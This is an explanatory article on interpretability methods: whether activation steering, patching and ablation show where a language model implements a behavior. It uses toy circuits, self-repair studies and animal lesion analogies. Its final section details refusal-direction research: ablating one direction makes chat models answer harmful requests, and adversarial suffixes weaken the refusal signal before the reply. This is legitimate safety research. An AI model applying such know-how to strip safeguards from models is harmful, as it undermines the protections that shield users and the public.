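# Sufficiency versus necessity in inferring localization from activation steering

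## Steering, patching and ablation, and what it means to locate a behavior

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal activations as it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. In the most common form, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer, and the model then writes warmer text, answers in Chinese, or refuses a request it would otherwise have met. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use steering both to control models and as evidence about where a model carries out a behavior. Whether a successful edit at one place shows that the model carries out the behavior there depends on how the model's parts connect, what exactly the edit does, and what it means for a behavior to have a location.

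### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probability of choosing each one.

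Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. An attention head copies information from the stream at earlier positions into the stream at the current one; each layer has many heads, which work in parallel and add their results independently. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a wide bank of simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the whole layer in two lines, in a simplified form:

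u = h + attention(h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h′ the stream as it leaves. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reports its experiments on Alpaca-7B, a small model with 32 layers of 32 heads, for a total of 1,024 heads, and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. An activation is any of the model's internal vectors, either the stream at some layer and position or the output of a single head or MLP.

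This additive design makes it harder to say where a behavior is located. The residual stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, and whatever a head adds to it stays there for all later layers unless one of them deletes it. An edit to the stream at layer 10 therefore changes the input to every component from layer 10 onward, at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If the output changes, something downstream responded to the edit, but the change alone doesn't identify what.

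### Directions and components

Most steering research assumes that models represent properties of a text, such as its language or tone, as directions in activation space. A direction is given by a vector of length one, written r̂. The component of an activation x along the direction is the dot product r̂ · x, which measures how far x extends that way. For example, if x = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. So x splits into a piece along the direction, (1.2, 1.6), and a remainder at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6).

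Directions rarely line up with single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. A direction is also a different kind of thing from a head or a neuron, because many heads and MLPs can add to the stream along the same direction and many others can respond to it. Identifying the direction that matters for a behavior therefore tells us something about how the model encodes the behavior, but relatively little about which components produce it.

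To find a direction, researchers usually collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation on the prompts with the property and μ₋ the average on those without it. This is the difference in means. It yields one candidate vector for every layer and position, and as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains, the experimenter then chooses one of them as the steering vector.

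### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest edit is addition. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the activation x with

x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. In the toy case, adding 3r̂ raises the component from 2 to 5 and leaves the remainder alone. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed how little material this takes. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". Without the vector the model went on to an insult. With it, the continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They tuned both the strength and the layer by trial, which is usual, and it means that the "place" in a steering result is often just the layer where the vector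 happened to work best.

Directional ablation does the reverse. It subtracts from x its projection on the direction,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

so that the component becomes zero and everything at right angles stays as it was. The toy activation becomes (0.8, −0.6). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the input. Ablation removes only what is already there, and on an input where the component is zero it does nothing at all. That makes it a test of what the model itself puts along the direction. Zero need not be a neutral value, however, and some researchers set the component to its average instead. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, does this by subtracting (r̂ · (x − μ)) r̂, with μ the average activation at that layer. Whole parts can go the same way: zero ablation overwrites the output of a head or an MLP with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with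 its average over a dataset.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this by asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores an activation s, for example the output of one MLP layer. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite that layer's output with the stored one, so that x′ = s. If the scores shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", the patched layer carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer, head or position gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts matters. Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark stands, so the map leaves out any part that handles those shared features.

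Patching can also be confined to one direction. Only the component changes, to the value it had in the other run:

x′ = x + (r̂ · s − r̂ · x) r̂

Patched activations have an advantage over added vectors because the model produced them on a real input, whereas a vector added at high strength may push the residual stream to a point that no prompt would reach. Patching from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not (denoising) tests sufficiency, and patching in the opposite direction (noising) tests necessity.

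### A harmless example: the tone of a film review

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied all of these edits to sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. They wrote short film reviews from a template, filling the gaps with words such as "incredible" or "horrible", and looked for a sentiment direction in several small models. The five methods they used found largely similar directions. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 99% with the direction that a trained classifier found (100% would mean identical directions), compared with under 1% for a random direction.

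Tigges and colleagues tested steering on a glowing review that broke off at "I thought the movie was just very", adding increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the residual stream at the first layer. The completions became steadily more negative and stayed broadly coherent. The researchers were wary of this result alone because the added vector might push the activations outside their normal range, but their patching results reassured them. Using pairs of real reviews with opposite verdicts, they swapped only the sentiment component at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b. This reversed the model's verdict in 53.5% of cases when they used a direction optimized for its effect under patching, compared with 17.4% for the plain difference in means and 0.6% for a random direction. The method of finding the direction therefore mattered a great deal here, even though the directions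 from all five methods had looked much alike in GPT2-small.

The researchers then took reviews that a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, had classified correctly and ablated the optimized direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Since guessing between two labels would score 50%, the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing and kept the rest by some other means. Ablating the direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss, apparently because the model collects information about a clause's tone at the punctuation that follows it.

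An edit at the first layer was enough to make a review negative, but much of the information the larger model relied on was stored at commas, where attention heads had assembled it from earlier words. The steering result therefore doesn't show that a model determines a review's sentiment in the first layer.

### Three claims about location

When someone reports that they have localized a behavior, they may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

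The weakest claim is that a place is a *control point*, meaning that some edit there changes the behavior. Supporting it takes an edit that works and a check that the edit does more than disturb the model. Srivastav's experiments on output language include such a check. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, adding the language direction at layer 18 turned 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts into Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length at the same layer. Such evidence is real but easy to get, because control points tend to be plentiful. Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings by adding a vector, and found that the edit already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and then gradually weakened. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* treats the claim as close to a tautology, since it asserts only that an edit at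 the location can modify the behavior. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that inducing refusal with an edit shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not justify calling the place the refusal mechanism.

Failing to steer a behavior at one site also doesn't show that the behavior is located elsewhere. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied the point where a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. In all five models they tested in full, a layer-by-layer readout placed most of these decisions in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a single direction there corrected 13 of 14 errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy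 in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the sign and steering has to overcome a much larger margin.

A stronger claim is that a place is a *necessary component*, meaning that without it the behavior fails on inputs that normally produce it. To test this, one runs the model on those inputs, removes the component or patches in a value from a contrasting prompt, and checks that the behavior disappears while the model's other abilities survive, because a broken model also stops producing the behavior. Every necessary component is a control point, since removing it changes the behavior, but not every control point is necessary. Srivastav's results give an example. On Chinese prompts, adding the direction toward English switched the output smoothly across Qwen's middle layers. Ablating the direction at early and middle layers left the share of Chinese unchanged at 89%, and only ablation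 at the final layer lowered it, to 17.6%. This is not conclusive, since later layers may restore what an ablation at one layer removes, and the final layer is also where steering tended to collapse the text into repetition. Srivastav's interpretation is that the encoding of language is partly redundant. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out a further limit of removal tests, which can show that the model needs a component without showing what information it carries or why the model needs it.

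The strongest claim is that the behavior has a *compact implementation*, a small set of parts that the model itself uses to produce the behavior and that the behavior requires. To support this claim, the parts must produce the behavior on ordinary inputs, with no added vector. Removing them must destroy the behavior, and removing everything else must largely preserve it, a property known as faithfulness. No other set of similar size should work equally well. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a circuit can have backup parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that spare attention heads in a GPT2-small circuit took over when the main ones were removed, and an account that omits the spare heads can still look faithful. The set may also not be unique. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a report that a sparse set of neurons governs a model's hallucinations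 and concluded that such a set can predict and causally affect the behavior without being the only one that does.

The sentiment work partly meets this standard. For the template reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT2-small. Patching the circuit at the adjective and the verb reversed 97% of the model's predictions, and patching only the sentiment component at the same words reversed 58.3%. They suspected that they had missed some of the circuitry, and they had focused almost entirely on attention heads rather than MLPs.

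Removing a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, by deleting parts of a model requires knowing which parts the disposition depends on. A control point is a place where adding a vector can trigger the behavior. Finding one doesn't show that the behavior depends on it, because the model may normally produce the behavior by a route that deleting the control point would leave intact.

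## What sufficiency and necessity tests show in small circuits

Denoising and noising often pick out different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate why with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel", the vector that represents the word as it enters the model, to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words at that position and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random English words.

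Noising starts from the run on "Nobel Peace" and overwrites one part at a time with its value from the random words. Overwriting the head's output gives the neuron "Peace" mixed with a random word, and the model no longer predicts "Prize". Overwriting the embedding of "Peace" has the same result, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" mixed with a random word. Overwriting the neuron's output directly removes its push toward "Prize". Noising therefore identifies the head, the neuron, the embedding of "Peace", and the embedding of "Nobel", which the head copies.

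Denoising starts from the random words and restores one part at a time. Restoring the head's output pairs "Nobel" with the wrong word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" pairs "Peace" with the wrong word, so the neuron doesn't fire in either case. Only restoring the neuron's own output brings "Prize" back, so denoising finds only that component.

Two features of the circuit explain the difference. The neuron needs both words, so restoring one has no effect while the other is still wrong. The neuron's restored output also comes from a run where everything before it was intact, so it already contains the result of the head's copying. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching a component in a late layer carries over the results of clean computation in all the earlier layers. A successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which the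 relevant information passes, but gives little information about how many earlier components contributed.

They make the same point with path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings the behavior back. Preserving the behavior while corrupting everything else requires keeping those two connections clean, along with the one from the head to the neuron. Someone who ran only the denoising experiment would report that a single neuron completes the phrase, although on ordinary text that neuron never does so without the head.

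### Four circuits to work through

Four more circuits show how the two tests can agree, disagree or mislead. In each circuit, every part is 0 on inputs without the behavior and 1 on inputs with it, and the output either fires or doesn't. The sufficiency test sets one part to 1 on an input without the behavior. The necessity test sets one part to 0 on an input with it.

In the either-or circuit, the output fires when A + B reaches 1. Setting either A or B to 1 is enough to make it fire. On an input with the behavior, both parts are active and the sum is 2, so removing either one leaves 1 and the output still fires. Each part is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although removing both stops the behavior.

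With this arrangement, a search that removes parts one at a time and discards those that make no difference will keep only one of A and B. It discards whichever it tests first, which makes the other indispensable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran such searches on GPT2-small, drawing 30 circuits from different random seeds. The circuits varied less from run to run when the researchers combined noising with denoising. One test task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the IOI circuit, the connections feeding an either-or point almost all came from components with the same function, as one would expect of spare copies.

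The both-needed circuit fires only when A + B reaches 2. Setting only A to 1 gives a sum of 1, so the circuit doesn't fire. Removing A from an active input also leaves a sum of 1, so the output stops. Each part is therefore necessary, but neither is sufficient. In the IOI circuit, Chen and colleagues found that connections of this type usually came from components with different functions. They also describe a third arrangement, in which each part adds a share to a graded output and both tests find every part. These additive connections contributed most to the output, so results in real models tend to be matters of degree.

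The third circuit is a relay. Each of 100 detectors responds to some sign that the behavior is appropriate and, when active, adds 0.01 to a shared channel m, which could be a direction in the residual stream. Each of 100 downstream readers then adds m/100 to the output, which fires at 0.5. When all the detectors are active, m and the output both equal 1. Setting m to 1 on an input without the behavior makes the output fire, and setting m to 0 on an input with the behavior stops it, so the channel passes both tests. Removing a single detector or reader only lowers the output to 0.99. An experimenter would have to remove 51 detectors or 51 readers to stop the behavior.

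The channel is a necessary component, and editing it controls the behavior, but it only relays a signal from 100 parts that detect to another 100 that respond. A faithfulness test would reveal this, because keeping the channel and removing everything else would produce no output. If adding a direction induces a behavior such as refusal and ablating it prevents that behavior, those two results don't distinguish a small mechanism from a relay.

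In the weak-input circuit, the output fires when a + 0.05d reaches 1, and d never exceeds 1 on any natural input. On an input with the behavior, a and d are both 1, so the sum is 1.05. Removing d leaves 1, and the output still fires. Restoring d to its natural value of 1 on an input without the behavior gives only 0.05, so the output doesn't fire. Steering d to 20 gives 0.05 × 20 = 1, which makes the output fire even though d almost never affects it on natural inputs.

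On some inputs, however, d determines whether the sum reaches the threshold. If a is 0.97 and d is 1, the sum is 1.02, and removing d takes it below the threshold. In a necessity test, d would therefore appear necessary on borderline prompts and irrelevant on clear-cut ones.

| Circuit | Part | Set to its natural value, behavior absent | Removed, behavior present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or: A + B ≥ 1 | A (or B) | 1, fires | 1, still fires |
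| Both-needed: A + B ≥ 2 | A (or B) | 1, silent | 1, stops |
| Relay: output ≥ 0.5 | channel m | 1, fires | 0, stops |
| Relay: output ≥ 0.5 | one detector or reader | 0.01, silent | 0.99, still fires |
| Weak input: a + 0.05d ≥ 1 | a | 1, fires | 0.05, stops |
| Weak input: a + 0.05d ≥ 1 | d | 0.05, silent (fires if steered to 20) | 1, still fires |

### How steering differs from denoising

Researchers describe both steering and denoising as tests of sufficiency, but they test different things. Denoising tests whether the value a component actually takes during the behavior is enough to produce the behavior. Steering usually adds a tuned multiple of an average to the existing activation.

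An average activation can be a value that no prompt produces. Suppose half of the prompts that show a behavior give the activation (2, 0) and the other half give (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1). A later component that responds only when both numbers are at least 1 would respond to the average but to none of those prompts, so denoising with any single one of them would not activate it.

Besides the problem shown by the weak-input circuit, enlarging the vector can hide the fact that a circuit needs two parts. In the both-needed circuit, A fails the sufficiency test at its natural value but passes at double strength, because setting A to 2 brings the sum to the threshold without B.

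Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for judging how far an edit goes. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the asserted fact, and record how strongly a given neuron responds to each. With m the midpoint of the two responses and Δ the second response minus the first, an edit that sets the neuron to v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

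A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. If the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2 and Δ = −2, and an edit that sets it to −5 has a dose of −7. Ahmad and colleagues compare doses beyond −1 to steering with a multiplier above one, since both inject more of the contrast than the opposite statement would. Their measurements followed a simple rule between +1 and −1 but flattened out beyond −1, so the team doesn't extend the rule to larger edits.

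The scale also applies to removal. Setting the example neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it past its response to the false statement. Zeroing the neuron here is therefore a strong push toward the opposite answer, even though it looks like deleting the neuron's contribution. When researchers replace an activation with zero, a dataset average, or an activation from a random prompt, the dose varies with the data from pair to pair, whereas a paired swap fixes it at −1.

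### When later components compensate

To interpret a removal test, researchers assume that the rest of the model works as before. In language models, later components often change what they do after a removal, so the behavior survives the loss of a part that normally produces it. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large,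 since removing a layer might also damage the layers that depend on it.

The later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers replaced the output of the attention heads at layer 18, the attention heads at layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer, also pushed it down less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between a layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. Compensation had earlier been attributed to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but dropout can't be the only cause because the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

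McGrath and colleagues reduce the effect to a toy formula, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. Suppose f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Then for u = 1 the intact output is 1 + 0 = 1, and the output after removing x is 0 + 1 = 1. Removing x has no effect on the output, so x fails the necessity test even though it produced the entire output in the intact model. This is the either-or circuit with f as a backup. Philosophers of causation call it preemption, when one sufficient cause keeps another from acting. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the concept to argue that methods that rely on ablation probably overlook many components, and that nobody yet knows how many or of what kind.

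Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair extends beyond factual prompts and whole layers by removing individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text from their training distribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as repair by later components. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some repair, but it was partial, and the amount for the same head varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct word's logit.

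Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm. Before a transformer computes its logits, this step rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's length. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains, including other components' contributions to the same answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that depends on the head subtracts 0.7, removing the head removes both, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

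Measurements of the IOI circuit in GPT2-small show how much a removal test can miss. Three attention heads in this circuit, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit margin between the correct and the competing name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

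Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. To find such backups, they measure the effect of removing each head, repeat the measurement with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was disturbed.

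Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found that one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. A dormant backup should respond only when the signal falls below some level, but the measured responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at others reasonably well. On this account, the opposing units, which they call counterweights, were already acting against the verdict, and removing the signal reduces their opposition. They would also oppose an edit that drives the verdict the other way, so a steering experiment can understate a component's influence just as a removal test can. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI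 circuit fitted the same pattern.

The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the paper acknowledges that its fit doesn't exclude other smooth curves. A result in another setting suggests that both accounts may be partly right. In an experiment on Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads involved in retrieving information. As the number of removed heads increased, the net response of backup heads grew, while the heads that suppress copied words lost nearly all of their suppressive effect.

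Either way, a behavior that survives the removal of a part may still depend on that part in the intact model. The disagreement still matters for mapping the circuit, because counterweights act on every ordinary input and so belong in any full account of how the model reaches its answer, while dormant backups contribute nothing on those inputs.

### When removal disrupts something else

Compensation makes a part look less important than it is, but removing a part can also make it look more important, when other parts rely on it for something unrelated to the behavior. Suppose an output fires when a + k reaches 6, where a is 0 or 1 depending on the input and k is always 5. Setting k to zero prevents the output from firing on any input, so k looks necessary. Replacing k with its average, which is also 5, changes nothing. The behavior depends on k being present, but k carries no information about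 when the behavior should occur. Neuroscientists would call its role permissive rather than instructive.

Real ablations have the same problem because they can leave the model in a state that no input produces. Rushing and Nanda removed the output of one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text reduced the norm of the residual stream on about 91% of those tokens, replacing it with the head's average output did so on about 99%, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. Zeroing a head could raise the correct word's logit even when the head had been contributing to it. They suspect that some reported self-repair results from pushing the model into unfamiliar states, and they recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed during the test.

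Corrupting the input carries similar risks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt the input in denoising experiments. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made MLP layers around layer 16 look especially important. With word replacement that peak was barely visible, and across their settings it was two to five times lower. On the IOI task, noise made a head in the first layer appear to harm performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms, so the restored part looks important partly because of that damage. They present the evidence as tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks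 word replacement gave the sharper peak.

### Temporary and permanent lesions in animals

Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when they silence part of a brain, but they can also wait to see whether the behavior recovers. Otchy and colleagues showed in 2015 that temporary inactivation and permanent lesions can lead to different conclusions about what a region does. In the songbird case that *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes, briefly silencing one forebrain region disrupted the bird's behavior, which would normally suggest that the region was responsible for it. The deficit actually came from the effect on a downstream area. Once that area had adjusted its activity, the behavior recovered even though the silenced region was still inactive. Similar conflicts have appeared in motor and sensory areas of other animals, where a short inactivation causes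 severe deficits but animals with permanent lesions are unaffected or recover within days.

Ablating a component while a language model runs resembles temporary inactivation in animals. The later layers receive an input they have never had before and have no time to adjust to it, so the behavior may fail because those layers are disrupted, even if the component contributed nothing to it. Deleting the component and then training the model further on general text would be closer to a permanent lesion. Recovery would still have two possible explanations, as it does in animals. The component may never have been directly involved, or another part may have learned to take over.

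*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that an inactivation that spreads beyond its target exaggerates the deficit, and that sparing part of the target can preserve some of the behavior. Ablating a whole layer risks the same exaggeration, while ablating a single head risks underestimating the deficit.

Brains also have something like backup heads. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals had received cocaine. A different group of cells, quiet until then, became active instead, but it did not carry the same association, so the animals lost their preference for the place.

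An almost exact counterpart of the either-or circuit controls rapid eye movements in primates. *Methods matter* reports that electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, produces such a movement. Permanently destroying one of them causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Stimulation alone would have suggested that each area controls eye movements by itself, and a single lesion, judged after recovery, would have suggested that neither is needed. Only the double lesion showed that the animal needs at least one of them.

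## Adding and removing one direction: the refusal experiments

In language models, adding a direction to the activations is the counterpart of electrical stimulation, and ablating it is the counterpart of a lesion. The best-known study to do both concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to follow ordinary instructions and decline harmful ones, and the refusals are easy to count because they often open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction they describe as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

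They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions. They computed a candidate for every layer and several token positions by taking the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. They then tested the candidates on 32 validation prompts of each kind and kept one direction per model. In the final tests, on new prompts, they ablated the direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones.

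In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Bar charts for the other models also show frequent refusals before ablation and far fewer after it. In the addition test, the models refused harmless requests that they would otherwise have answered.

A broken model also stops refusing, so besides looking for stock refusal phrases, the team had a classifier judge whether each reply contained harmful content. Arditi explained in an online discussion of the work that a model reduced to repeating the word "turtle" would count as not refusing, but its replies would also count as safe. Ablation lowered both the refusal score and the safety score, which means the models were answering the requests and not just producing noise.

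### One layer for adding, every layer for removing

The team added the vector at a single layer but ablated the direction at every layer and token position. The addition shows that later layers can turn a larger component along the direction into a refusal. The ablation shows that the model doesn't refuse when its activations never have a component along the direction. Neither result shows that refusal depends on what the model has already computed at the layer where the team added the vector.

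Suppose the model refuses if the final component along the direction is at least 1. Each of four layers adds 0.5 along the direction on a harmful request and nothing on a harmless one, so a harmful request ends at 2. Adding 1 after the first layer on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Ablating the direction after only the first layer on a harmful request removes 0.5, but the remaining layers add 1.5, so the model still refuses. Ablating it after every layer leaves 0, and the model doesn't refuse. An experimenter who added the direction after the first layer and ablated it after every layer could correctly call the direction necessary and sufficient, but the first layer would be sufficient without being necessary.

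In the real models, the gap between the two edits may be smaller than the design suggests. Arditi reported in the same discussion that ablation matters only within a narrow range of layers, and that the team ablated everywhere because it was simpler. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) looks for such a range directly, in models that take recorded speech as input. It scores how strongly the model favors the opening of a refusal over the opening of a helpful answer at its first output token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the direction at one layer changed this score by 7.10, while ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02 at any site. The paper defines a "causal band" as the layers where the change is at least half of 7.10. This cutoff is a convention, and a band of layers still contains many heads and neurons.

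Other experiments add and subtract at the same place, which makes the two results easier to compare. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted harm-related wording at the end of requests to eight models, and they refused more often. Subtracting each model's own direction from the altered request removed between 41% of that increase (in a Llama model) and 92% (in the two most responsive models). Adding the same amount to the original request raised refusal in all eight models by 0.04 to 0.39, compared with at most 0.02 for random directions of equal length. So the direction accounts for a large part of the effect there, but rarely all of it.

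The gap between the effects of adding and removing a direction can be much wider. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a direction at one layer turned up to 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Subtracting it by less than the activation's own length left 26 to 30 of 30 existing refusals in place. A larger subtraction might have removed them, but it would also have moved the activations further from anything the model normally produces.

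### What selecting for both tests implies

Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate direction that did best on three criteria at once. Ablating it had to stop refusals on the harmful validation prompts, adding it had to produce refusals on the harmless ones, and ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The final tests used new prompts, so the results can't be an accident of the validation set. However, a model with 30 layers and 4 token positions would yield 120 candidates, and the researchers discarded every one that did poorly. The results therefore show that at least one direction passes both tests, but provide little evidence about how many others would. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction.

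Several directions can pass both tests in the same model. Suppose the model refuses when a + b reaches 1.5, where a and b are its components along two different directions, each equal to 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Ablating either direction lowers the sum on harmful requests to 1, so the model stops refusing them. Adding 1.5 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. Two experimenters who each found only one of these directions would report different directions as the single necessary and sufficient one.

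*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that this happens. The researchers searched for directions that are independent in a strict sense, meaning that ablating one barely changes the model's component along the other. In Gemma 2 2B they found a direction that was independent of the difference in means and still controlled refusal. They then found several more, each independent of all the earlier ones, whose ablation made the model answer harmful requests much more often than ablating a random vector did. The effect shrank with each new direction. The paper suggests that either the added constraints make the search harder or a model has only a limited number of such directions. Either way, the word "single" in the title of the 2024 study fits only in the sense that ablating one direction is enough to stop most refusals. The harmful requests in that study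 also represent one broad kind of refusal, and other kinds may involve other directions.

### Which components write to the direction

A direction that passes both tests may still be only a channel, like the one in the relay circuit, with many components writing to it and many reading from it. To study the writers in one model, Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues projected each component's output onto the refusal direction to measure its contribution on harmful requests, then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most. They chose the number eight, so it is not an estimate of how many heads write to the direction.

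They studied these heads to understand adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply when they follow a harmful request. Arditi described the pattern in the discussion. With the suffix present, the component along the direction stayed high at the tokens of the request but was much weaker at the last tokens before the reply. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so this suggests that normal refusal includes transferring the signal to the point where the reply begins. The observation comes from a single model, but it supports the claim that the model ordinarily uses the channel, because no one added a vector or ablated anything.

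An earlier experiment by Arditi shows how adding a direction can be sufficient to produce a behavior even when the outputs of the components that write it, at their natural strength, are not. *Refusal mechanisms* tested Llama-2-7b-chat on 32 instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object, half of them harmful and half harmless. Activation patching from the harmful runs into the harmless ones identified six attention heads that pushed the model toward refusal. Patching in the outputs of all six at their natural strength had only a partial effect. When asked how to make a pie, the model offered to help but warned that it couldn't supply a recipe with illegal ingredients. At twice the natural strength, it refused outright while still mentioning pies.

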